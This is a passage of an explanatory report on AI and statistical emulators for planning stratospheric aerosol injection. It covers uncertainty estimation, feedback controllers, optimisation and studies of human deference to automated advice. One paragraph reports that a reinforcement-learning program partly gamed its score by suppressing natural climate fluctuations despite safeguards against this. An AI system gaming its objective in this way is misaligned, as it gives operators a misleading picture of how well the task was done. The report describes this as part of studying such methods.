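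Generative emulators such as Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flows produce many maps from different random noise and use their spread to represent uncertainty. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* cautions that this spread does not normally cover uncertainty from the choice of training data and inputs, or about whether what the network learned still holds in a different place or a changed climate. For injection, the samples mainly reproduce the variability of CESM, which produced nearly all the injection runs in the training data. Even ten thousand maps might not include one in which the tropical rain belt responds as it does in E3SM. Retraining the network can also change its answer, and emulators that different groups trained on the same record disagreed widely.

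### Estimating parameter and structural uncertainty

Researchers estimate most of these errors with ensembles, which are sets of runs that differ in one chosen respect. Changing the starting conditions reveals internal variability, changing uncertain parameters shows how much those parameters affect the results, and using different models gives some idea of structural uncertainty. Testing parameters takes many runs, so researchers often use an emulator in place of the climate model.

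A Gaussian process is a popular choice because it estimates its own uncertainty. It treats the unknown response as a smooth curve and considers every curve that passes through, or close to, the training runs. Near a training run the possible curves agree, and further away they spread apart. With a single noise-free training run and a common assumption about smoothness, the standard deviation of a prediction is

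σ(d) = s · √(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

where *d* is the distance from the training run, *s* is how much the response varies overall and ℓ is the distance over which it typically changes. Suppose the run injected 12 million tonnes a year, *s* is 0.5 °C and ℓ is 6 million tonnes. The uncertainty is 0.24 °C at 15 million tonnes, 0.40 °C at 18 and 0.50 °C at 24. It never exceeds 0.50 °C, however far the plan is from anything simulated, because the builder's assumptions set that limit.

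Mansfield, Nowack and colleagues (2025) built such an emulator from HadGEM3, a British climate model. It has nine inputs, including carbon dioxide, methane and sulphur pollution from six regions. They ran 80 simulations to train it, following a rule of thumb of about ten per input, and 18 more to test it. The emulator predicts surface temperature over the first five years after a change. It worked well across most of the range but not for very large aerosol changes. A large injection programme would be such a change, though in a different layer of the atmosphere. Mansfield and colleagues also attribute part of the emulator's error bars to the climate model's internal variability, but they don't specify how much.

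Researchers can estimate the parameters of simple climate models from observations. *MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems* (Haario, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of FaIR with 20 physical parameters. FaIR is the model the Simulator uses to estimate warming without injection. The paper uses an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a set of parameter values, runs the model and tends to keep sets that fit the historical temperature record. The sets it keeps give a range of future temperatures. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter would take 10²⁰ runs, or about 3 trillion years at one second each. The algorithm needs about 100,000 runs, which take a little over a day at the same speed.

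Haario and colleagues then train a neural network on the surviving sets to produce the range directly, and they note that the network adds its own error. All the sets use FaIR's equations, so the range doesn't account for any mistakes in those equations. Farley and colleagues suggest a similar approach for CIDER, which currently has a single best value for each fitted number.

Training on several parent models is the most direct way to include structural uncertainty. Farley and colleagues have fitted CIDER to two models so far, and they propose fitting it to more so that users can see what each version predicts for the same plan. Keeping the versions separate matters because, if one parent moves the rain belt north and another moves it south, an emulator trained on both may predict no shift, which neither parent simulates.

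Reflective plans machine-learning emulators whose uncertainty estimates would represent the spread between several models. Its separate proposal to bring up to ten more models into GeoMIP would help estimate that spread more precisely. If fourteen independent models had the same 0.33 °C spread, the 95% interval for the true spread would narrow from 0.19–1.2 °C to about 0.24–0.53 °C. New models that borrow existing aerosol code would narrow it less.

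### Conformal prediction and its condition

An uncertainty range is well calibrated if it contains the truth as often as it is supposed to, so 90% ranges should be right about nine times in ten. Conformal prediction adjusts the ranges of any emulator to achieve this, without assuming anything about the shape of its errors. A developer sets aside *n* cases with known answers, records the size of the emulator's error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% range, the developer takes the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and puts that much on either side of each new prediction. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest error. The method then guarantees that

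P(truth lies within the range) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted failure rate, here 0.1.

The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. A new injection plan from the same family as the calibration plans, run in the same climate model, might meet this condition.

Even then, developers would need more full simulations than they have. Farley and colleagues tested CIDER on four plans in its American parent model that they had not used to fit it. The years within one simulation depend on each other, so each plan counts as roughly one case. With four plans, the formula for a 90% range uses the fifth smallest error, but there are only four errors, so the range would have to be infinitely wide. The method needs at least nine plans for a 90% range and 19 for a 95% range. With four, the strongest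 guarantee available is 80%.

The condition fails completely for the real climate, because every calibration case with sustained injection comes from a simulation, while the prediction would be for the actual planet. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) describes two ways to relax the condition. One gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, which works if the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The other corrects the guarantee according to how much the new conditions differ from the old ones. Neither helps when the historical record contains nothing like the new conditions, because there would be no similar cases to weight and the correction would leave no guarantee.

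*Quantifying uncertainty in climate projections with conformal ensembles* (2024) combines climate models with observations to put conformal ranges on ordinary climate projections. Doing the same for injection would require assuming that the models' errors under a thick haze resemble their past errors. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that machine-learning emulators generally made larger errors as conditions moved away from the training data, in every region and for every type of network they tried. Ranges calibrated on the past would therefore probably be too narrow.

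The method works fairly well for ordinary weather. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, calibrated temperature forecasts on 2017–2018 and tested them on 2019–2021. When each grid square had its own calibration, the 90% ranges contained the right answer close to 90% of the time, with no clear drift over the three years. But squares tended to miss on the same days, so the share of the globe that the ranges covered had 3 to 10 times the day-to-day variance it would have had if the squares were independent. The share seldom fell below 80%, so this was a modest problem for the world as a whole. It matters more to a government that cares about one region, where neighbouring squares are likely to be wrong together.

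### From a coarse map to a local one

Reflective's *Downscaling simulations* notes that mountains, coastlines and valleys are much smaller than a climate model's 100 km squares. Researchers who study crops or water supply therefore downscale the output, estimating finer detail from the coarse map.

In September 2026 CarbonPlan, a non-profit that analyses climate data, released a set of downscaled simulations of stratospheric aerosol injection. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) describes the two statistical methods used to downscale output from two climate models. In the paper's example, 16 values on a 0.25° grid replace each value on a 1° grid. The methods estimate how detailed observations of past local weather relate to the models' coarse simulations of the past, then apply that relationship to the simulated future.

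Different methods can give different answers from the same simulation. Suppose a model simulates 2.0 mm of rain a day in the past and 1.6 mm under injection, while past observations at a farm show 3.0 mm. One method might subtract the model's change of 0.4 mm and predict 2.6 mm, a fall of 13%. Another might apply the model's percentage change and predict 2.4 mm, a fall of 20%. Both are simpler than the methods CarbonPlan used, but both are reasonable, and the coarse simulation cannot show which is right.

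The dataset combines two climate models with two downscaling methods, so a crop researcher can repeat a study on all four versions. If the results differ more between methods than between climate models, downscaling is the larger source of uncertainty for that question. Zarakas and colleagues released the data partly to encourage this kind of comparison. Two models and two methods are a small sample, though, and both methods are statistical.

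Statistical downscaling assumes that the relationship between coarse and local climate stays the same. If a valley has been 3 °C colder than its surrounding square, the method will generally keep it about 3 °C colder. Injection might change that difference, for instance by changing how long snow lies on the valley floor. Regional climate models avoid this assumption by simulating local physics, but Zarakas and colleagues did not consider them for this project because they need far more computing. Whichever method researchers choose, the 16 new values will contain any error in the original one, so the finer map is no more certain even though it looks more precise.

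### Uncertainty that cannot carry a probability

Each year adds an example of the climate's internal variability, so scientists can reasonably say that a certain fluctuation has a 5% chance. With enough held-out simulations, they could also estimate probabilities for an emulator's misfit. Putting a probability on structural uncertainty requires treating the existing models as a fair sample of the possibilities, yet dropping a single model changed the spread by more than a third. There is no comparable sample for estimating the chance that a war would interrupt a programme in its twentieth year.

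The economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty without them in 1921. Several methods help people decide when the odds are unknown. Lavery and Scharf (2025) use strategic foresight, in which participants together imagine how decisions about solar geoengineering could unfold over the next decade. In a related exercise, one group drafts rules for responding to a surprise and another invents events that would make those rules fail. These methods can expose a weakness in a plan, but they do not show how likely that weakness is to matter.

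Researchers disagree about how well climate simulations already handle surprises. *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* (2026) argues that scenarios should include sudden events and societies' reactions. Daniele Visioni, who reviewed the draft, objected that it ignored much of the existing discussion about scenarios and criticised a "strawman" instead. Benjamin Sanderson, replying for the paper, reported significant revisions. CIDER's three-party test partly supports Visioni's objection, since it already included one party stopping for good. But the researchers chose the interruption and the others' reactions in advance, so the test did not simulate how governments would respond.

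When planners can list the possibilities but can't assign them probabilities, they can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The four GeoMIP models are a simple example if the planner has to fix the injection amount in advance.

| Fixed injection (million tonnes a year) | Largest miss in any model | Model with the largest miss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.71 °C too warm | UKESM |
| 12 | 0.37 °C too cool | MIROC |
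| 15 | 0.73 °C too cool | MIROC |

This rule selects 12 million tonnes without requiring anyone to say which model is most likely to be right. But one extreme model can determine the choice, and so can leaving a model off the list. For example, adding a fifth model in which 2.2 °C of cooling is needed and cooling per tonne is average would make 15 million tonnes the better choice.

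## Letting software choose the injection strategy

A planner can compare three fixed injection amounts in a small table, but there are too many combinations of latitude, amount and date to compare that way, so researchers use software to search them. The software needs a numerical goal and a way to predict how well each plan would meet it. George Ban-Weiss and Ken Caldeira first treated injection as an optimisation problem of this kind in 2010.

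### The controller that sets each year's injection

Most of the major injection simulations leave the yearly amounts to a feedback controller. The usual version tries to hold three summaries of the temperature map at target values:

T0 = average of T(ψ)

T1 = average of T(ψ) · sin ψ

T2 = average of T(ψ) · ½(3 sin²ψ − 1)

Here T(ψ) is the average temperature at latitude ψ, and each average covers the Earth's whole surface. T0 is the global average temperature. The factor sin ψ runs from −1 at the South Pole to 1 at the North Pole, so T1 rises when the north warms more than the south. The factor in T2 is −½ at the equator and 1 at the poles, so T2 rises when the poles warm more than the tropics. Earth System Grid's *SO2 injection control and feedback simulations* contains the first runs of this type, which held three temperature features at their 2020 levels until 2099 under a very high emissions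 scenario.

Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, explain how the controller works. It starts from a best guess of the injection needed and then corrects for past misses. For global temperature, this amounts to

injection = a·W + b·e + c·E

where W is the warming expected by that year, e is the latest gap between actual and target temperature, and E is the sum of all the gaps so far. In the American model CESM2, about 10 million tonnes a year cools the planet by 1 °C, so a is about 10. If W is 0.3 °C, the best guess is 3 million tonnes. Suppose the planet is 0.1 °C too warm, the gaps so far add up to 0.4 °C, and b and c are both 2 (invented values). The controller adds 0.2 and 0.8 million tonnes, for a total of 4 million.

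The controller then divides the total among four latitudes, starting with all of it at 15° north and 15° south. If one hemisphere is too warm, the controller moves some of the sulphur into that hemisphere, at 15° and 30°. If the poles are too warm, it moves some of what remains at the 15° sites to 30° north and south. It therefore gives global temperature first priority and the poles last.

A real programme could do the same with measured temperatures. This would correct an emulator's error in the amount of sulphur, but not errors in anything the controller doesn't measure. The controller could also overreact to natural fluctuations, adding sulphur after an El Niño year whose warmth would have faded anyway.

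### Same targets, different climates

Climates that meet all three targets can still differ. Lee and colleagues ran two 150-year simulations in CESM2 with the same rise in carbon dioxide, the same targets and the same four latitudes. The best guess covered all three targets in one simulation but only global temperature in the other, where the controller managed the remaining two targets by correcting misses.

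The first simulation ended up injecting mostly at 15° south, and the Atlantic overturning circulation kept weakening, though more slowly than without injection. The second moved towards 30° north and south, and the circulation stopped weakening. Each outcome reinforced itself. A weaker circulation carries less heat north, which makes the north relatively cool, so the controller puts more sulphur in the south, where it does less to support the circulation. The first simulation left the North Atlantic much colder and south-western Europe drier. Global rainfall ended about 6% below its pre-industrial level in both simulations because it wasn't one of the targets. These are single runs of one model, and by the end they were offsetting more than 5 °C of warming, much more than anyone proposes.

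The researchers then changed the best guess in ARISE-SAI, a more realistic 35-year experiment that others have used to study crops, monsoons and extreme weather. The original controller put about 60% of the sulphur at 15° south and about 20% each at 15° north and 30° south. The modified controller met the same targets with about 40% at 15° south, 35% at 30° south and 25% at 30° north. Some of the resulting differences in temperature and tropical rainfall were statistically significant. Crop studies based on ARISE-SAI therefore partly reflect a technical setting that crop researchers had no reason to question. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their controllers' targets and priorities, and the reasons for them.

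### Searching for the best mix

A controller can manage only as many goals as it has independent adjustments. Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, searched for mixes of seven latitudes that would do well on many goals at once. They used existing CESM2 simulations to calculate the climate change that each of seven basic strategies leaves behind for every degree of warming it cancels. The software then chose the share of the cooling, x, that each strategy should provide by minimising

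J = Σᵢ wᵢ · (Σₖ xₖ βₖᵢ)²

where βₖᵢ is the change that strategy k leaves in quantity i, such as rainfall in one grid square, and wᵢ is the weight given to that quantity. The shares add up to 1, and no latitude can have a negative injection. Like CIDER, the method assumes that the effects of different latitudes add up, but it ignores timing.

One mix came close to preserving five large-scale features of the 2008–2027 climate together: global mean temperature (T0), the temperature difference between the hemispheres (T1), the temperature difference between the equator and the poles (T2), the position of the tropical rain belt and September Arctic sea ice. No mix could preserve both global temperature and global rainfall along with any of the other features. The researchers also scored the changes in every grid square and found a trade-off between temperature and rainfall. The best plans for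 temperature injected mostly at the equator and at 60° north and south. The best plan for rainfall left the tropics too warm and the poles too cold.

### What became of the reinforcement learning proposal

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed giving software much more freedom. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours those that score well. Each year, their program would choose one of ten amounts of haze for each of 73 latitude bands, which gives 10⁷³ possible combinations. Its score would depend on the place where rainfall and temperature had moved furthest from their pre-industrial averages.

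Training such a program takes a huge number of attempts, and HadCM3, a fairly fast British climate model, took about 15 hours to simulate one year on one processor. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold therefore planned to train the program on a neural emulator fitted to 2,000 samples from HadCM3, then check the resulting strategies in HadCM3 or other models.

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, cited the proposal as an initial attempt. Agrawal and Schroder de Witt described a follow-up in a conference abstract, *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric Aerosol Injections* (2023), which contains no results. Neither publication reports a trained program. Quan, Koll and colleagues wrote in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored reinforcement learning in geoengineering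 research.

Quan and colleagues trained a program in a simplified climate model instead of an emulator. Each month it set the haze in seven latitude bands, and it was penalized as temperature and the balance of rainfall and evaporation moved away from today's. After 34 attempts of 30 simulated years each, its total penalty had fallen from 400 to 99, compared with 124 for the best constant haze they tried. They have not compared the program with the usual feedback controller, and neither the ocean nor the haze moves in their model. They estimate that training in a full climate model might take about two months on 2,000 processors.

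The program also learned, without being told, to use about 50% more haze at first than later when injection began only after the planet had warmed, to overcome the heat stored in the ocean. Quan and colleagues point out that although this is a good solution to the problem as they had written it, operators might be unable to increase the haze so quickly while still testing the technology and its effects. They had also worried that the program would raise its score by suppressing the climate's natural fluctuations, so they scored it on five-year averages. It still suppressed them slightly in one of the three tasks.

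### Optimising by gradient

The newest method uses climate models that can calculate, in one pass, how a small change in each adjustable quantity would affect the goal. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the ocean by 4 °C in such a model. Their software then chose how much to cool the sea surface in five latitude bands to return the land to its original temperature. Because weather is chaotic, the calculation becomes unreliable after about two weeks, so the software optimised eight days at a time. The chosen cooling removed about 92% of the warming over land.

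When the only goal was average land temperature, the software concentrated the cooling at the equator and dried out the tropical rain belt. When the goal was to restore the whole map of land temperatures, the error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller, even though neither goal included rainfall. The second plan used about 10% more cooling. Dubey and colleagues conclude that researchers should also judge a plan on quantities outside its goal. They describe the work as a demonstration because it changes the sea surface directly, which leaves out the aerosols and the ocean's response.

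### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An emulator's errors do more damage when software uses it to select a plan. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the emulator's score for each has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan with the highest score is the one whose error raises its score the most. On average, the largest of 100 such errors is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 0.25 better than it is. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

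| Equally good plans compared | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

Selection can still help when the plans differ in true quality. If that quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best-looking of 100 plans will appear about 0.28 better than average but will actually be about 0.06 better, because four-fifths of its apparent advantage is error.

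These figures assume that the errors are independent, but similar plans share most of their error, so searching 10,000 small variations is more like searching a few dozen distinct plans. If the errors of any two plans had a correlation of 0.75, the figure for 100 plans would halve to about 0.13. Errors that all plans share don't affect the ranking, though they make every forecast wrong.

A systematic error can also distort the search results. Because of CIDER's warm-north bias, software that used it to balance the hemispheres would probably put too much sulphur in the north every time.

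Brody and colleagues gauged the size of the problem in their own search by comparing their method's prediction for the usual four-latitude plan with a full simulation of it. The prediction looked better than the simulation by about half the gap between the simulation and the supposed best plan for temperature. Natural variability was about as large. They could not tell whether any plan would beat the existing one on temperature. They were more confident that a better plan for rainfall probably exists, but the improvement would be hard to detect until the programme was cooling the planet by about 1 °C.

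### Checking the winner

Rerunning the winning plan in a physics-based model gives it a new score whose errors did not affect its selection. If a planner reruns ten finalists and picks the best, some selection error returns, equal to about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the new errors.

The best injection plan depends heavily on the climate model, so optimising in one model isn't enough. In their 2026 comparison, Brody and colleagues found that the American model needed injection mostly at low latitudes and the British one mostly at high latitudes. The models disagreed mainly about the pattern of greenhouse warming, and less about the effects of the sulphur. Injecting at both 15° and 60° in each hemisphere worked reasonably well in both models, but a planner who had optimised in only one would not have known to look for that compromise. Dubey and colleagues replayed their own plan in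 two other models, and it beat uniform cooling in both, though the replay in NeuralGCM lasted only about a year before the model became unstable.

Planners can also make the software penalise uncertainty. Suppose plan X has a predicted error of 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.15, and plan Y has a predicted error of 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.05. If the software adds the two numbers and picks the lower total, it chooses Y, which scores 0.30 against 0.35 for X. The penalty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate, which should include the spread between models, as Reflective plans to do.

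The simplest precaution is to restrict the search to tested conditions. For example, CIDER's developers checked it against three temperature targets, but not against a programme twice as large. A restricted search may miss a better plan outside the limits. Agrawal and Schroder de Witt's abstract describes a way to widen the limits safely by alternating between training the program and updating the emulator. Each update can add full simulations of the kinds of plan the program has started to choose, where the emulator's errors matter most.

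### Whose rainfall, and compared with which year

Even with a perfect emulator, someone must decide what counts as a good result. Suppose plan A makes region 1 6% wetter and region 2 8% drier, while plan B makes region 1 10% drier and region 2 4% wetter. The software can mix the two plans in any proportion, and their effects add up. Each of the first three goals in the table is to minimise a weighted sum of the squared changes.

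| Goal | Share of plan A | Rainfall in region 1 | Rainfall in region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions count equally | 52% | −1.7% | −2.2% |
| Region 1 counts nine times as much | 61% | −0.3% | −3.3% |
| Region 2 counts nine times as much | 38% | −3.9% | −0.6% |
| Make the worst change as small as possible | 50% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

Each row is the best answer for its goal. A weight of nine might reflect a larger population or more political influence. Brody and colleagues weight by area in their main example, so a square kilometre of the Southern Ocean counts as much as one in Bangladesh. Their second example counts only land. Both examples treat a wetter year as equally bad as a drier one, though the drier year would probably be worse for a farmer in the Sahel. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested weighting by population and by how well each place could cope.

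The baseline climate is also a choice. Brody and colleagues try to restore the climate of 2008–2027, ARISE-SAI aims for that of 2020–2039, and the 2019 proposal aims for the pre-industrial climate. A country that has become wetter since the baseline period might not want its old rainfall back. The labels can also be misleading. In Farley and colleagues' work, "1.5 °C above pre-industrial" means the average for 2020–2039 in the American model and for 2014–2033 in the British one.

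Software gives no weight to risks left out of its goal. Brody and colleagues' best plans relied heavily on injection at the equator, but when they removed that option, the results were not detectably worse and the programme needed about 3 million tonnes less sulphur a year. The goal of the original search did not include saving sulphur, making the plan easier to stop, or avoiding dependence on a single country's airfields.

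### Best-case scenarios

Critics think these omissions create a bias. PreventionWeb's *Climate engineering* summarises an argument by Sean Low, Matthias Honegger and others that models of solar geoengineering and carbon removal tend towards best-case projections that leave out technical failures and messy politics. Plans based on these projections can create a false sense of certainty that weakens the pressure to cut emissions. The researchers also argue that modellers' choices are never neutral, because a scenario contains hidden judgments and then becomes a benchmark for later discussion. They recommend involving more stakeholders and being more open about how the models work.

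Optimisation is especially open to this criticism, since its purpose is to find the best case. One reply is that an explicit goal is easier to contest than an expert's intuition. Anyone who objects to weighting by area can change the weights, rerun the search and show the difference. Searching with explicit goals can also find compromises. Farley and colleagues found a plan that would have satisfied all three parties in their uncoordinated scenario, although the two that kept injecting settled on a different one.

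The reply is convincing for the weights, provided that the people affected have access to the tools and somebody listens to them, but not for failures that nobody has included in the model, such as a war that halves the fleet. The two controllers that produced different Atlantic climates had identical published targets, so a public debate about the targets alone would have missed the setting that mattered.

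### AI as an operating system for the climate

Hughes's preprint *AI for Climate Stabilization* (20 August 2026) describes AI as the "core operating system" of planetary climate stabilisation, with real-time emulation and control replacing the slow workflows of Earth system models. For solar geoengineering, Hughes claims in the abstract a 65% reduction in "hydrological distortion" and automatic caps on forcing that limit the risk of termination shock.

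*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* quotes the engineers MacMartin and Kravitz, who called deployment "one of the most critical engineering design and control challenges ever considered". No committee could calculate the yearly adjustments to the injections by hand, and every serious simulation of a managed programme already uses an algorithm to do this.

The 65% figure is hard to interpret because the abstract does not give the climate model or the point of comparison. Dubey and colleagues' optimised plan reduced the typical error in land rainfall by about 68% compared with leaving the warming alone, but uniform cooling of the same strength reduced it by about 62%. The optimised plan therefore improved on uniform cooling by only about 16%. A 65% reduction would be remarkable if measured against a sensible simple plan, but ordinary if measured against doing nothing.

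Speed would also help less than the preprint implies. In Dubey and colleagues' tests, cooling that varied through the year did no measurably better than constant cooling with the same pattern. The Atlantic circulation in Lee and colleagues' simulations took decades to diverge. An operator would usually have to wait for evidence from the real climate, and the injection emulators still depend on Earth system models for training. NeuralGCM, one of the models Hughes names, became unstable after a year.

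A cap on forcing would make termination shock smaller but no less likely, and if software enforced the cap by cutting injection sharply, the cut could cause the shock. Somebody would also have to choose the cap, and a low one would allow more warming. *Planetary Cooling Pathways* (Hughes, 2026), a second preprint of the same date, leaves much less to software. It proposes allowing aerosol injection only alongside binding, large-scale carbon removal, and it sets out governance under a United Nations oversight council.

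## Why people defer to a model's answer

In any injection programme, someone will have to decide whether to believe an emulator's map. Psychologists have studied decisions like this since the 1990s, mostly in cockpits and hospitals. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag.

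An emulator could lead to both errors. If CIDER's map showed little change in a country's rainfall where the full Earth system model would show a drought, a minister who relied on the map would act on wrong advice. CIDER also doesn't represent seasons, so it cannot show that a rainy season will fail. A minister who took the lack of a warning as good news would make the other error.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

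Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so students could catch every mistake by checking them.

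Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. The aided students also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions.

The project's final report to NASA, Skitka's *Automation*, shows that blind trust doesn't fully explain why people defer to an automated aid. The aided students believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they deferred to it while underrating it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors. The aid was also useful, as students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it.

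Professional pilots made similar errors. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a false alert announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire, and none of them supported the alert, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that the pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An adviser's sincere memory of checking an emulator's result is therefore weaker evidence than a written record of the check.

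### Professionals who received wrong answers

Recent experiments have used AI in place of the cockpit aid. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

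Physicians who received AI recommendations with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received the unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, the gap on the affected cases was roughly twice as large. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The 20 hours of training that participants received did not remove the problem, though the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

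A streak of correct answers may make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The suggested ratings, which supposedly came from an AI system, were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

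Evidence that appears to support a model's answer can also lead people to defer to it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant that cited medical sources. Physicians answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought one did. The study did not assign citations at random, so some physicians may have rated a citation as supportive because they were already changing their minds.

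Time pressure can also worsen the errors people make when they defer to a model. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. They gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Under a time limit they did this no more often, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

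These rates can't be compared directly because the tasks differ, and some rates count every decision while others count only those where the advice was wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only about 7%.

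The effort of checking probably explains some of the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A student in Skitka's experiment could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, whereas checking an emulator's map of a new injection plan takes a full run of an Earth system model.

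AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost never declined to answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy partly restored their willingness to decline. For many questions about regional rainfall under aerosol injection, the correct answer is "we don't know", but a climate emulator still produces a complete map.

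### What reduces the error

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one of the better-supported remedies for deference. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. Two of the groups judged 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of which were deliberately misleading. When the advice was misleading, trainees who recorded their own judgement first were right 54% of the time and copied the recommendation in full 26% of the time. Those who saw the advice first were right 37% of the time and copied it in full 47% of the time.

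The two groups did about equally well when the advice was good, at 65% and 66%. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss from judging first. The correct answers came from a panel of experts, so they are less certain than biopsy results.

Before opening the emulator's map, a climate adviser could write down how much cooling to expect and which way the tropical rain belt should move. This would help catch a result that contradicts basic physics, but not an error that the adviser and the emulator had both learned from the same climate models.

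Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students working alone or in pairs. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The other remedies made no significant difference: telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and giving the pilot a second crew member. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that students missed. A government that simply assigns a second person to read an emulator's output may gain little, particularly if both people look only at the map.

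The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Making professional pilots accountable in a similar way had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. These pilots may simply have been more careful, so the result doesn't show that feeling accountable causes careful checking.

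Stating how reliable a tool is can help people who know how to use that information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Among 702 young, university-educated members of the public, the description made almost no difference. A user told only that an injection emulator had been "tested" might not realise that it had been tested against climate models.

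### Why explanations often fail

Explaining an AI's answer often doesn't stop people from deferring to it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment in which wrong suggestions led both tutors and members of the public into error, with or without explanations.

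*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an explanation can raise the average score without helping people spot mistakes. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input and an explanation in words. The extra detail made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They followed 77.4% of correct advice, compared with 67.8% among those who saw only the overall advice. But they rejected only 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8%.

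The detailed version did better because most of the advice was right. The table shows estimated results for a less reliable AI, using the same rates and assuming that people behaved the same way. Each figure is the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice.

| Share of AI advice that is right | Overall advice only | Detailed advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
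| 75% (the experiment) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
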